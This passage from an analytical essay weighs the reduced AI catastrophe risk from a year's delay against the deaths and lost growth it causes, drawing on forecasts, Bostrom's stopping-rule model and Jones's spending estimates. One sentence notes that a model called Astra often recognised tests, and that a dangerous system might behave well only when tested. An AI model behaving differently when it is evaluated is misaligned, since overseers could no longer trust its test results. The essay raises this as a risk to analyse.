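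Confounding can also hide part of the effect. Forethought suggests that current methods may be unusually safe, because today's models learn from human writing and gain a deep understanding of human values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to align. If TAI comes in the 2040s, developers are more likely to have moved to another method, which raises the risk in those worlds. A one-year pause in 2027 probably wouldn't change the method, so this confounder makes the forecasts understate the value of the year.

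The two biases needn't cancel, and the size of each is a guess. If confounding accounted for half the slope of the median vote, a year would be worth about 0.6 points. If a change of method made late worlds as much as 15 points riskier by 2050, and nothing else confounded the forecasts, a year would be worth almost 2 points.

Forecasters could avoid much of the problem by comparing two versions of one world. For example, someone could ask them to estimate the risk if TAI arrives in 2030, and then if a verified agreement freezes the largest training runs throughout 2028 and delays TAI to 2031, assuming the same companies and methods in both cases. A second question could replace the agreement with a chip shortage. The differences between the answers would still be guesses, but they would be guesses about R(T) − R(T+1) for a stated cause of delay.

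### Starting risks and shared sources

Most of the larger figures rest on a starting risk of 50% or more, which many forecasters reject. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting general questions) put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The middle 90% of all answers ranged from about 0.0001% to 37%.

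If an extra year removes 13% of the risk, it lowers the risk by about 0.05 percentage points on the superforecasters' figure and 0.4 on the experts'. Both risk figures are a little too low to compare directly with the other estimates because they leave out a loss of control that people survive, but no plausible adjustment for that would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to 50%.

The tournament also asked about earlier dates, and the superforecasters' estimates rise from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These estimates are cumulative and grow as it becomes more likely that dangerous AI exists at all, so the increase is not evidence that later AI is more dangerous.

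Estimates of the starting risk depend heavily on the question, even on a single website. In October 2025, 142 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance of yes on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). The site's risk forecasts by arrival date were 28% for the 2030s and 50% for the late 2020s. Catastrophes that leave people alive, or that take longer than five years, explain some of this difference. The rest could come from differences in who chose to answer.

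Forecasters in this field also influence one another. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. The group put the risk from AI at 25% when the corresponding Metaculus estimate was 2% to 2.5%. Most members had read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings, and some had joined through social connections. Discussing the best available argument is a sensible way to prepare, but afterwards the members' forecasts are no longer independent evidence. Greenblatt and Lifland each appear in both the table of estimates and the thread's votes.

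The summit survey has the same weakness. One commenter estimated that its attendees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and noted that organisers had recommended memos arguing for some of the positions they then asked about. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes decided which memos became prominent and that many people had thought about the questions beforehand. Selection is clear from the forecasts. The middle half of attendees gave years between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the same range for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ and the surveys were two years apart, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

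Rounded figures can also produce precise-looking slopes. Lifland called his forecasts a very rough translation of his intuitions, and his five figures fall in equal steps of 5 points. If he rounded each to the nearest 5, the true drop from the late 2020s to the 2030s could be anything from 0 to 10 points, so a year would be worth between 0 and 1.3 points. Taking the median of 40 such guesses hides the rounding but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

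Scoring will not soon show who was right, either. The Metaculus questions by arrival date close in 2125, so forecasters have little reason to worry about their score, and no one would be alive to receive a score after an extinction. FRI looked for earlier evidence that could settle the disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair of opposing participants differed by 22.7 points, and one of the most useful questions resolving by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

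Better questions may help somewhat. In another study, interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The panel was small, but the same method could produce questions about delay, such as whether protections built during a company's pause still work on its next model.

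## Setting the gain against the costs of waiting

Even if an extra year removes 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk, the delay may not be worth it, because people die while waiting for TAI. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If a safe TAI would cure diseases and reverse ageing, a year's delay would deprive many of those people of a much longer life.

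The survivors also lose out, because better medicine and higher incomes reach them a year later. And the wait exposes everyone to another year of background risk from wars, pandemics and other disasters that TAI doesn't cause.

How much these losses matter depends mostly on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only people alive now, while the impersonal view also counts future generations. People who agree on every forecast but disagree on this question can differ by a factor of a million or more in how much weight they give a year's delay.

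### Bostrom's stopping rule

Bostrom's 2026 model uses the person-affecting view. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so the model sets everyone's yearly risk of death at m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, m1 = 1/1400, or 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately.

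If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever the risk was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a heart condition that would eventually kill the patient without the operation. Some critics compare it with Russian roulette instead.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Let p be the risk at launch, and let it fall at the rate s as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer has three effects, which are easiest to compare as yearly rates:

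- The risk falls by s × p.
- People die at the rate m0, and each loses a chance of 1 − p of reaching the long life. This costs m0 × (1 − p).
- People live through the waiting time itself. A year is 1/1400 of the long life, so this is worth m1.

Waiting pays as long as s × p + m1 is larger than m0 × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the point at which to stop waiting and launch:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (s + m0).

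If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is 0.105 and p* is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes 8 months to fall to that level. If safety work removes 50% a year, s is 0.693, p* is 3.4%, and the wait is 2.6 years. Both waits, and the others below, agree with Bostrom's table.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
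|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

(One figure in his table is a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out.)

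If the initial risk is 20%, the optimal wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety work gets faster. When progress is slow, the risk removed in a year doesn't outweigh the deaths caused by the delay, so waiting isn't worthwhile. When progress is very fast, waiting is well worth it but soon ends, because hardly any risk is left after a year or so. The optimal wait is longest, at about 3.3 years, when safety work removes roughly a quarter of the risk each year.

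### The price of a year

On this model, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least m0 × (1 − p) − m1. At a 20% risk, that is 1.9 percentage points, or just under 10% of the remaining risk. The threshold falls from 2.3 points at a 5% risk to 0.4 at 80%, because people who die waiting lose less if the launch would probably have failed.

Greenblatt guesses that five years could halve the risk, which implies a fall of 13% a year. That is enough to justify waiting, but only for about two years if the risk starts at 20%. The Metaculus forecasts by arrival date imply a fall of 5% a year, and the median vote in Lifland's thread implies 2%. Someone who used either figure as the value of a delay would launch at once.

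The number of deaths caused by waiting depends on how many years later TAI actually arrives. If one company pauses and a rival overtakes it, the pause adds little safety but also causes few deaths.

However, 1.9 points is probably too high for a short delay. Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 1/40, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The model gets the average remaining lifetime right but spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate of 0.8%, the loss from the first year of waiting falls from 1.9 points to about 0.55, which is under 3% of a 20% risk. If the death rate stayed at 0.8% and safety work removed 10% of the risk each year, the best wait starting from a 20% risk would be about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive would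 rise as they aged, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than eleven years, but still years long.

The assumption of a 1,400-year life matters as much. Bostrom considers a launch that only raises average remaining life from 40 years to 60, perhaps because nobody manages to reverse ageing. The now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 33%. If 1/60 replaces 1/1400 in the stopping rule, a year's wait is justified when it cuts risk by at least 0.3 points, and the wait from a 20% risk is nearly eleven years. So the case for hurrying depends on radical life extension that arrives soon after TAI and reaches most people. One reader doubted that it would reach most people and imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the treatment, which would barely change average life expectancy.

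The acceptable risk also varies between people. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch at a 48% risk, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, which takes four years if it starts at 20%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents.

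### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one by one. The waits here are for safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year:

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, and life after TAI twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
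| Discounted, and life after TAI ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, and people averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means valuing a year less the further off it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, so there is less reason to take risks to get it and it makes sense to wait longer.

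A better life after TAI favors a shorter wait, because each year of waiting is then a year spent in the worse condition. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting also shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. But even if life after TAI were infinitely good, it would be best to launch immediately only if the risk were below 34%, given 10% progress and a 3% discount rate. Above that, waiting raises the chance of reaching that life by more than death and impatience reduce its value.

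Risk aversion lengthens the wait again. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula, fitted to surveys, in which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable instead of twice. Starting from 20%, this raises the wait from zero to 1.1 years.

These changes don't justify waiting for decades when safety work goes at a moderate pace, but they can when progress is very slow. With a 3% discount rate, a 50% risk and safety work that removes 1% a year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with none in the basic model. The answer therefore depends most on how people feel about the distant future when they expect slow progress.

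### New information during the wait

The death rate may change during the wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI already exists, the risk is 20%, and safety work goes through the phases of fast and slow progress described earlier. The best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. If AI short of AGI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause would shrink to under seven months. If medicine had already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, it would lengthen to 3.3 years, or to 6.3 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments must pass clinical trials before they save many people, while AI-designed weapons could spread quickly.

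Testing lets a decision-maker base the launch on results instead of setting a date in advance. Bostrom models a decision-maker who does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels between. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario above, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker still does better overall by launching safe systems early and delaying dangerous ones. In another scenario, with slower progress, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the risk.

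These tests can miss a danger by chance, but the system can't deliberately pass them. Astra often recognised tests, and if a dangerous system behaves well whenever it recognises one, a run of passes would shorten the wait when it should be longer.

### Objections to the person-affecting model

Most critics of the paper objected to the view, not the arithmetic. One reader compared it to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it. The reader argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked the survival of the species for a slim chance of immortality.

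Bostrom replied that he considers the view only one part of a more plausible ethics, though worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life.

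That seems right, but it is harder to know how much weight people would give to the future if they had to make sacrifices for it. A defender of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

Giving even a small weight to future generations can greatly lengthen the optimal wait. One reader rebuilt the basic model and asked how long people would wait if they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and annual safety progress of 10%, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%. Waiting much longer than Bostrom's optimum reduces the life expectancy of people now alive by fairly little, so the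 exact optimum is a poor guide for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations.

Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. AI might obey a few powerful people who keep everyone else in servitude. Someone in the same discussion replied that servants are useless once machines do everything better, and the critic answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. Bostrom's model omits such outcomes, but they are easy to add. If servitude is as bad as the long life is good, a given chance of it counts twice as heavily as the same chance of death. If every failure were of this kind, the best wait starting from a 20% risk would be about seven years instead of eight months.

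Readers also asked why superintelligence would be the only way to avoid dying. Medicine might slow ageing without it, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) might let people wait. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would favour a later launch. He thought current preservation methods might already work, though hardly anyone signs up for them, and that anti-ageing research had been slow. A critic complained that he models the effect of such a breakthrough but never estimates its probability, although he models safety progress with four phases and eight scenarios. The complaint is fair because, by his own account, a foreseeable breakthrough could make it reasonable to wait 50 years.

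Following the rule would not make people postpone forever, because the risk falls while they wait, so next year's calculation gives a shorter delay. A reader had argued that it would, since each year the living again have 40 years left and again decide to wait. Bostrom does see a related danger in human behaviour. If the people in charge are never old or sick, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

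### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, most of what a catastrophe destroys is the future. Bostrom summarises his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be best if they lower existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay gives up a billionth of that. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it in expectation, which is worth ten million years of delay.

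On this view the price of a year is close to zero, and what matters is whether the wait itself could destroy the future. The same stopping rule applies if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, b, takes the place of individual mortality:

p* = b / (s + b).

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts b at about 0.003 points a year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the world should launch when the risk falls to 0.03%, which takes 62 years from a 20% start. Safety work probably won't keep up that pace for six decades, but even at a slower pace the best wait would be far longer than 8 months.

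Waiting could also lose the future if a pause became permanent. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, and thinks it more likely if a broad political movement against AI imposes the pause, or if a strict worldwide regime leaves nowhere for development to continue. If a year's pause had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban, and the launch would otherwise have had an 80% chance of success, the pause would have to reduce risk by 0.8 percentage points just to compensate. Many people would dispute this calculation's premise that never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, since humanity could still have a long future without it.

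### What economists would pay

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) places a high value on reducing that risk even without counting future generations. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

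His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $13,400 per American. If the risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%. Spending nothing is best only in some cases, mainly when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

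By comparison, the $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026 is about $5 per American. An extra year is worth less if more spending can replace it. If a government could buy the same safety with more money, nobody would have to die because of a delay. But the shortage of mentors and senior staff limits how much safety extra money can buy, and money can't shorten work that has to be done in sequence.

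Jones's numbers can be used to estimate roughly what delay costs, though his paper doesn't do so. In his 2024 work on the same subject, he considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. If growth would otherwise be 2%, a year's delay leaves everyone about 8% poorer in each later year than they would have been. That loss matters less as people get richer, because in his model doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much. With a 1% discount rate, the total loss is worth about 0.7 of a year's consumption today, or $41,000 per person. If removing a percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 per person, a year's delay is worth the cost when it removes at least about 0.4 points.

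This leaves out medicine. Jones reports that if AI also lowers mortality, taking relatively large risks can be worthwhile, a result he calls surprising. In his earlier work, by contrast, life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and it may be best to slow or even stop a dangerous technology. His models and Bostrom's therefore agree that a small cut in risk justifies a year's wait if AI mainly makes people richer, but that the cut must be much larger if AI also keeps them alive.

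### Exchange rates people accept

Some people say directly how much extra existential risk they would accept to avoid a year's delay. In the exchange about whether five years could halve the risk, Greenblatt gave about 0.1%, or 0.002% if deaths were the only harm from waiting. His opponent, apparently Barnett, thought the common-sense figure was nearer 1%. A third participant put society's figure at about 0.01%.

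The table compares these with the costs of waiting above. The last column gives the share of a 20% risk that an extra year would have to remove to justify the delay.

| Source of the price | Points of risk per year of delay | Share of a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, deaths only | 0.002 | 0.01% |
| Third participant, for society | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Greenblatt, all costs | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Lost growth, with Jones's values | 0.4 | 2% |
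| Bostrom's model with the real death rate | 0.55 | 3% |
| Barnett, common sense | 1 | 5% |
| Bostrom's basic model | 1.9 | 10% |
| Bostrom's model, discounted, life twice as good | 2.9 | 14% |

Barnett's figure is close to what you get by simply counting deaths. If 0.8% of people die each year and a catastrophe kills everyone, a year's deaths are as bad as a 0.8 percentage point risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt's figure for deaths alone is about 400 times smaller, so he must think a catastrophe is about 400 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. This gives the future a lot of weight, but far less than the impersonal view would if it counted every possible descendant equally.

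Deaths account for only a fiftieth of his full rate of 0.1%, so the rest must come from other costs, such as something going wrong during the wait. Someone who accepts his rate should welcome almost any delay that reduces the risk, since even the slow decline in Lifland's forecasts, 0.8% of the remaining risk a year, exceeds 0.5%. Someone who accepts Barnett's rate would need to believe one of the faster estimates of that decline to favor waiting.

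The third participant's figure is harder to interpret, because societies don't behave as if they had a single rate for trading delay against risk. A government that acted on the 0.01% figure would give up a year of TAI's benefits to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, yet in 2026 governments let companies train and release systems without testers being able to tell whether the systems were safe.

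### A shock during the wait

Background risk is probably the largest uncertainty in these estimates. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a shock from outside AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One reader of Bostrom's paper estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war and similar disasters at perhaps 1%. If such a shock were as bad as a failed launch, and the launch had an 80% chance of success, each year of waiting would lower the overall chance of success by 0.8 percentage points, which is eight times Greenblatt's whole rate.

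The effect on the best waiting time is large on either view:

| Yearly chance of a shock that ends everything | Best wait, future generations counted | Best wait, Bostrom's basic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 62 years | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 4 months |
| 1% | 8 years | None |

(All of these start from a 20% risk, with safety work that removes 10% of it each year.)

But most shocks would not end civilisation. The same reader thought that a nuclear war might set it back a hundred or a thousand years. On the impersonal view, such a war matters little unless it makes the later arrival of TAI more dangerous, for example by leaving a less careful government in charge. If one shock in ten did permanent damage, the expected loss from a 1% yearly chance of a shock would fall to about 0.1 points, the same as Greenblatt's rate. Bostrom points out that such a war matters more on the person-affecting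 view, because a war that kills a billion people is terrible for those alive now even if humanity later recovers.

The shock also counts against waiting only if TAI would have prevented it. An aligned superintelligence might help governments avoid wars and stop pandemics, but its arrival could start a war if one country feared that another was about to gain a permanent advantage. In that case, a year's delay mostly postpones the danger. An agreement between two countries to suspend large training runs may make war less likely during the year if inspectors from each can check the other's data centres, but it could make war more likely if one side suspects the other of breaking it.

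## A worked estimate from start to finish

The prices of waiting are in points of catastrophe risk. The 2.8 points that a normal year of research adds are points in the chance of solving the safety problem, so they need converting before anyone can compare the two. The simplest conversion is

R = q × (1 − P),

where P is the chance that researchers solve the problem before TAI arrives and q is the catastrophe risk if they don't. A solution removes the whole risk, and without one the risk stays at q.

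### The inputs

The table labels a value "measured" if it comes from a count, "judged" if it is a guess based on evidence, and "assumed" if it was chosen mainly for convenience.

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 600 | Measured, roughly |
| Growth of the field | 21% a year | Measured, from a fitted curve |
| Research stock | 3,150 researcher-years | Calculated from the first two, if growth was always 21% |
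| Work the problem needs | 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, every doubling equally likely | Assumed |
| Duplication between researchers | None (λ = 1) | Assumed |
| Catastrophe risk without the extra year | 20% | Judged |
| Risk if researchers solve the problem | 0 | Assumed |
| Multiplier for the route | 0.05 to 0.75 | Judged |
| Gain from institutions | 0.2 points a year | Judged |

Even the measured inputs are soft. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, for example, against McAleese's 30.

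The range of difficulty has the least evidence behind it, but McAleese offers some comparisons in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He estimates that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers from 1990 to 2003, or at most 39,000 researcher-years. The ITER fusion experiment has had about 2,000 engineers and scientists since 2006, or some 38,000 person-years by 2025, and isn't finished. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took about 2,000 researchers in 2020. At the extremes, he lists 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one for the law of gravitation. These figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT with web search, but most fall inside the assumed range. The Human Genome Project and ITER are near its middle on a logarithmic scale.

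### From research to risk

The chance that 3,150 researcher-years are enough is ln(3.15)/ln(1,000), or 0.166. If the risk is 20%, q must be 0.20/0.834, or about 0.24. Each point of research success then removes 0.24 points of catastrophe risk:

| Safety labour during the extra year | Gain in the chance of success | Fall in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year, growing 21% | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
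| Tripled | 6.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Tenfold | 15.4 points | 3.7 points |

A q of 0.24 is a strong claim, because it means TAI would go well about three times out of four even if nobody solved the safety problem. Someone who puts q at 0.9 and still estimates a 20% risk must think there is a 78% chance that researchers already have what they need. On the same three-orders-of-magnitude range, a normal year is then worth 2.5 percentage points, nearly four times as much as with a q of 0.24. So two people who agree on a 20% risk can disagree widely about the value of a year if one is hopeful because TAI could go well without a solution and the other because a solution seems close.

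Substituting the formula for P into the one for R gives a shorter version:

value of the year = R × ln((S+L)/S) / ln(b/S).

The lower limit of the difficulty range, a, has dropped out, and the result depends on how far the present stock is from the upper limit, b. Updating on past failure also makes no difference. Someone who is sure that nobody has solved the problem yet sets q at 20% and uses the updated 3.3 points of research success, and 20% of 3.3 is again 0.7.

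By the formula, a normal year removes 3.3% of whatever risk there is. Starting from 50%, that is about 1.7 percentage points, while *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives one point a year. The gap is small given that the paper's figure was a judgement and this one depends on an assumed value of b.

Three simplifications could change the 0.7-point estimate. The first is the flat distribution. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project essay that sets out the logarithmic formula, Cotton-Barratt draws a smooth curve of belief beside the flat approximation, and the two differ by little more than a factor of two over the central range. An error of that size would put the value of a normal year between about 0.3 and 1.3 points.

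The second is that a solution may not exist. A one-in-five chance of that lowers the 0.7 points to 0.5.

The third is the assumption that no risk remains after researchers succeed. The 2022 paper counts alignment as solved when the risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is close enough to zero. But companies might have a working method and not use it. If 5 percentage points of risk remain after researchers succeed, and total risk is still 20%, a normal year is worth 0.5 points.

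A more serious worry is that P may not be a single number. If safety consists of many separate fixes, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a research field, P becomes the share of the work done, and the formula assumes that each fix removes its own share of the risk. Cotton-Barratt points out that nearly all the difficulty of a problem may lie in one part, so progress on the others helps very little. If that is true of alignment, and the hard part has no benchmark, most of a normal year's work would go to the parts that matter least.

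### Adding the route and the institutions

The 0.7 points apply to a normal calendar year, and the multiplier for each route reduces them. A separate term covers laws and oversight. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the year adds both rules and capacity to enforce them (0.34 points), a 40% chance that it adds only capacity (0.24 points), and a 20% chance that Congress overrides most state laws (−0.16 points). The average is 0.2 points for a full year. These values all depend on the illustrative figure of 2 points for good, fully enforced rules.

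Institutions gain only from the actual delay in TAI. After clawback, a year-long pause by the leading American companies delays TAI by about six months, so institutions gain 0.1 points.

| Route, lasting one year from now | Research | Institutions | Total | TAI arrives later by | Total per full year of actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower technical progress | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 11 months | 0.7 |
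| Scarce chips or power | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.7 |
| One company's pause | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2 months | 0.4 |
| Pause by leading companies | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 6 months | 0.6 |
| International limit | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 9 months | 0.7 |

The totals differ tenfold, but the last column varies by less than a factor of two. The deliberate routes have lower totals mostly because they delay TAI less. The downsides of waiting also depend on the actual delay, so comparing the 0.34-point total for the pause by leading companies with the downsides of a full year's delay would make the pause's ratio of downsides to benefits look about twice as high as it is.

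### Against the price of waiting

Greenblatt would accept about 0.1 points of extra risk to avoid a year's delay. By that standard every route in the table is worthwhile, since even one company's pause cuts risk by 0.4 points for each year it actually delays TAI. In Bostrom's basic model, when the risk is 20%, a year's delay must cut it by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile, and every route falls well short. The two comparisons use the same forecasts and differ only in their values.

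Starting risk can also change the verdict. Suppose the gain from institutions shrinks or grows in proportion to the risk. An international limit then removes about 3.5% of the risk for each year of actual delay, whatever the starting point. The table shows how high the risk must be before that is enough:

| Price of a year's delay | Delay is worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, all costs | 3% |
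| Bostrom's model with the real death rate | 17% |
| Bostrom's basic model | 40% |

So a forecaster who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.38% should reject the delay even using Greenblatt's estimate of what it would sacrifice, while one who puts the risk at 50% should accept it even in Bostrom's basic model.

Bostrom's test also measures something slightly different from R. He notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch, whereas catastrophe risk also includes a loss of control that many people survive. If half of humanity would survive the average catastrophe, a 20% risk counts as 10% in his model. An international limit then gains about 0.35 points per year of delay instead of 0.7, and the price rises from 1.9 to 2.2. Someone who cares only about how long people live should use the smaller figure, though most people would think that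 losing control for good is bad in itself.

### Which inputs move the answer most

An international limit that starts now is worth 0.5 points in total. The next table shows how that estimate changes when one input is varied at a time, with rows ordered by the size of the change.

| Input | Range | Total for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labour during the added year | Growing 21%, up to ten times today's level | 0.5 to 2.5 points |
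| Starting risk | 3% to 50% | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| Most work the problem could need | 1 billion researcher-years, down to 40,000 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Route | One company's pause, up to a chip shortage | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| How the limit ends | All at once, or with no catching up afterwards | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Past growth of the field | 16% to 56% a year | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Institutions | Congress overrides state laws, or both rules and capacity grow | 0.2 to 0.6 |
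| Duplication (λ) | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Labour has by far the largest effect on the estimate, and it is the input that depends on when the extra year happens. Tenfold labour is plausible only near TAI, with AI doing most of the work. An international limit at that stage would need about four times today's labour, with no loss to duplication, to reduce a 20% risk by enough to justify the delay in Bostrom's basic model. If λ is 0.5, even tenfold labour isn't enough, because a normal year at that level removes only 0.9 percentage points of risk. Duplication therefore matters more near TAI than its place at the bottom of the table suggests.

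The growth rate affects the result less than the effort put into measuring it would suggest. The row uses the widest range that McAleese's list allows, with the research stock recalculated for each rate. Replacing 21% with the more likely 26% raises the value of a normal year only from 0.66 to 0.78 points. An undercount matters even less if it applies equally to past and present researchers. If the field had been twice as large all along, as one reader of McAleese's analysis thought possible, a normal year would be worth 0.75 points. Better headcounts would therefore improve the result less than better estimates of the starting risk or of how much work alignment needs. If the upper limit on that work is lowered to 40,000 researcher-years, roughly the size of the Human Genome Project, a normal year is worth 1.5 points.

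Changing one input at a time also hides how far apart consistent views can be. One person might put the risk at 50% and expect an international limit just before TAI, with AI tripling safety labour. For that person, the limit delays TAI by about nine months and is worth 2.8 points. Another might put the risk at 3%, think the field has grown 16% a year with heavy duplication, and expect only the leading companies to pause. For that person, the pause is worth 0.03 points. The first should support a delay even in Bostrom's basic model, and the second should oppose it at Greenblatt's threshold of about 0.05 points for a six-month delay.

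### Errors to look for

Many estimates of this kind do contain mistakes, however, and five are common enough to check for every time.

- Counting AI labour twice. If AI raises safety labour tenfold near the end, a normal late year is worth 3.7 points. Multiplying again by 1.5 because late years are better gives 5.6, but Christiano's reasons for valuing late years already include AI doing much of the thinking. An estimator can use the higher labour or the late-year ratio. Using both requires a separate reason, such as more relevant systems to study, and a smaller ratio.

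- Mixing points with relative reductions. Reading the 3.3% of risk that a normal year removes as 3.3 points makes the year five times too valuable. The 2.8 points of research success are just as easy to mistake for points of risk.

- Valuing a late year at today's rate. An international limit that starts now gains 0.36 points from research, and one that starts just before TAI gains about 0.6, with the late-year ratio at 1.5. The opposite slip is at least as easy to make. People often defend a pause today by describing what researchers could do with a nearly transformative system, which they don't have yet.

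- Treating forecasts for different arrival dates as effects of delay. The median vote in Lifland's thread falls by 1.3 points a year, twice the value of a normal year here, but an unknown part of that fall is confounding. Halving the slope brings it very close to the worked estimate, though the agreement is worth little because the choice of a half is arbitrary.

- Leaving out the cases where the value is negative. Suppose a pause by leading companies has a multiplier of 0.35 if it goes as planned, and a 30% chance of putting a careless developer in front, with a multiplier of −0.3. The average is about 0.16, so the research gain falls from 0.23 points to 0.1. Bostrom also lists harms that appear only later. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes,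 where outsiders see less of it. The first of these is easy to put into numbers. A pause by leading companies is worth 0.34 points now and about 0.6 just before TAI. If pausing now lowers the chance of the later pause by more than about 55 percentage points, it raises the total risk.
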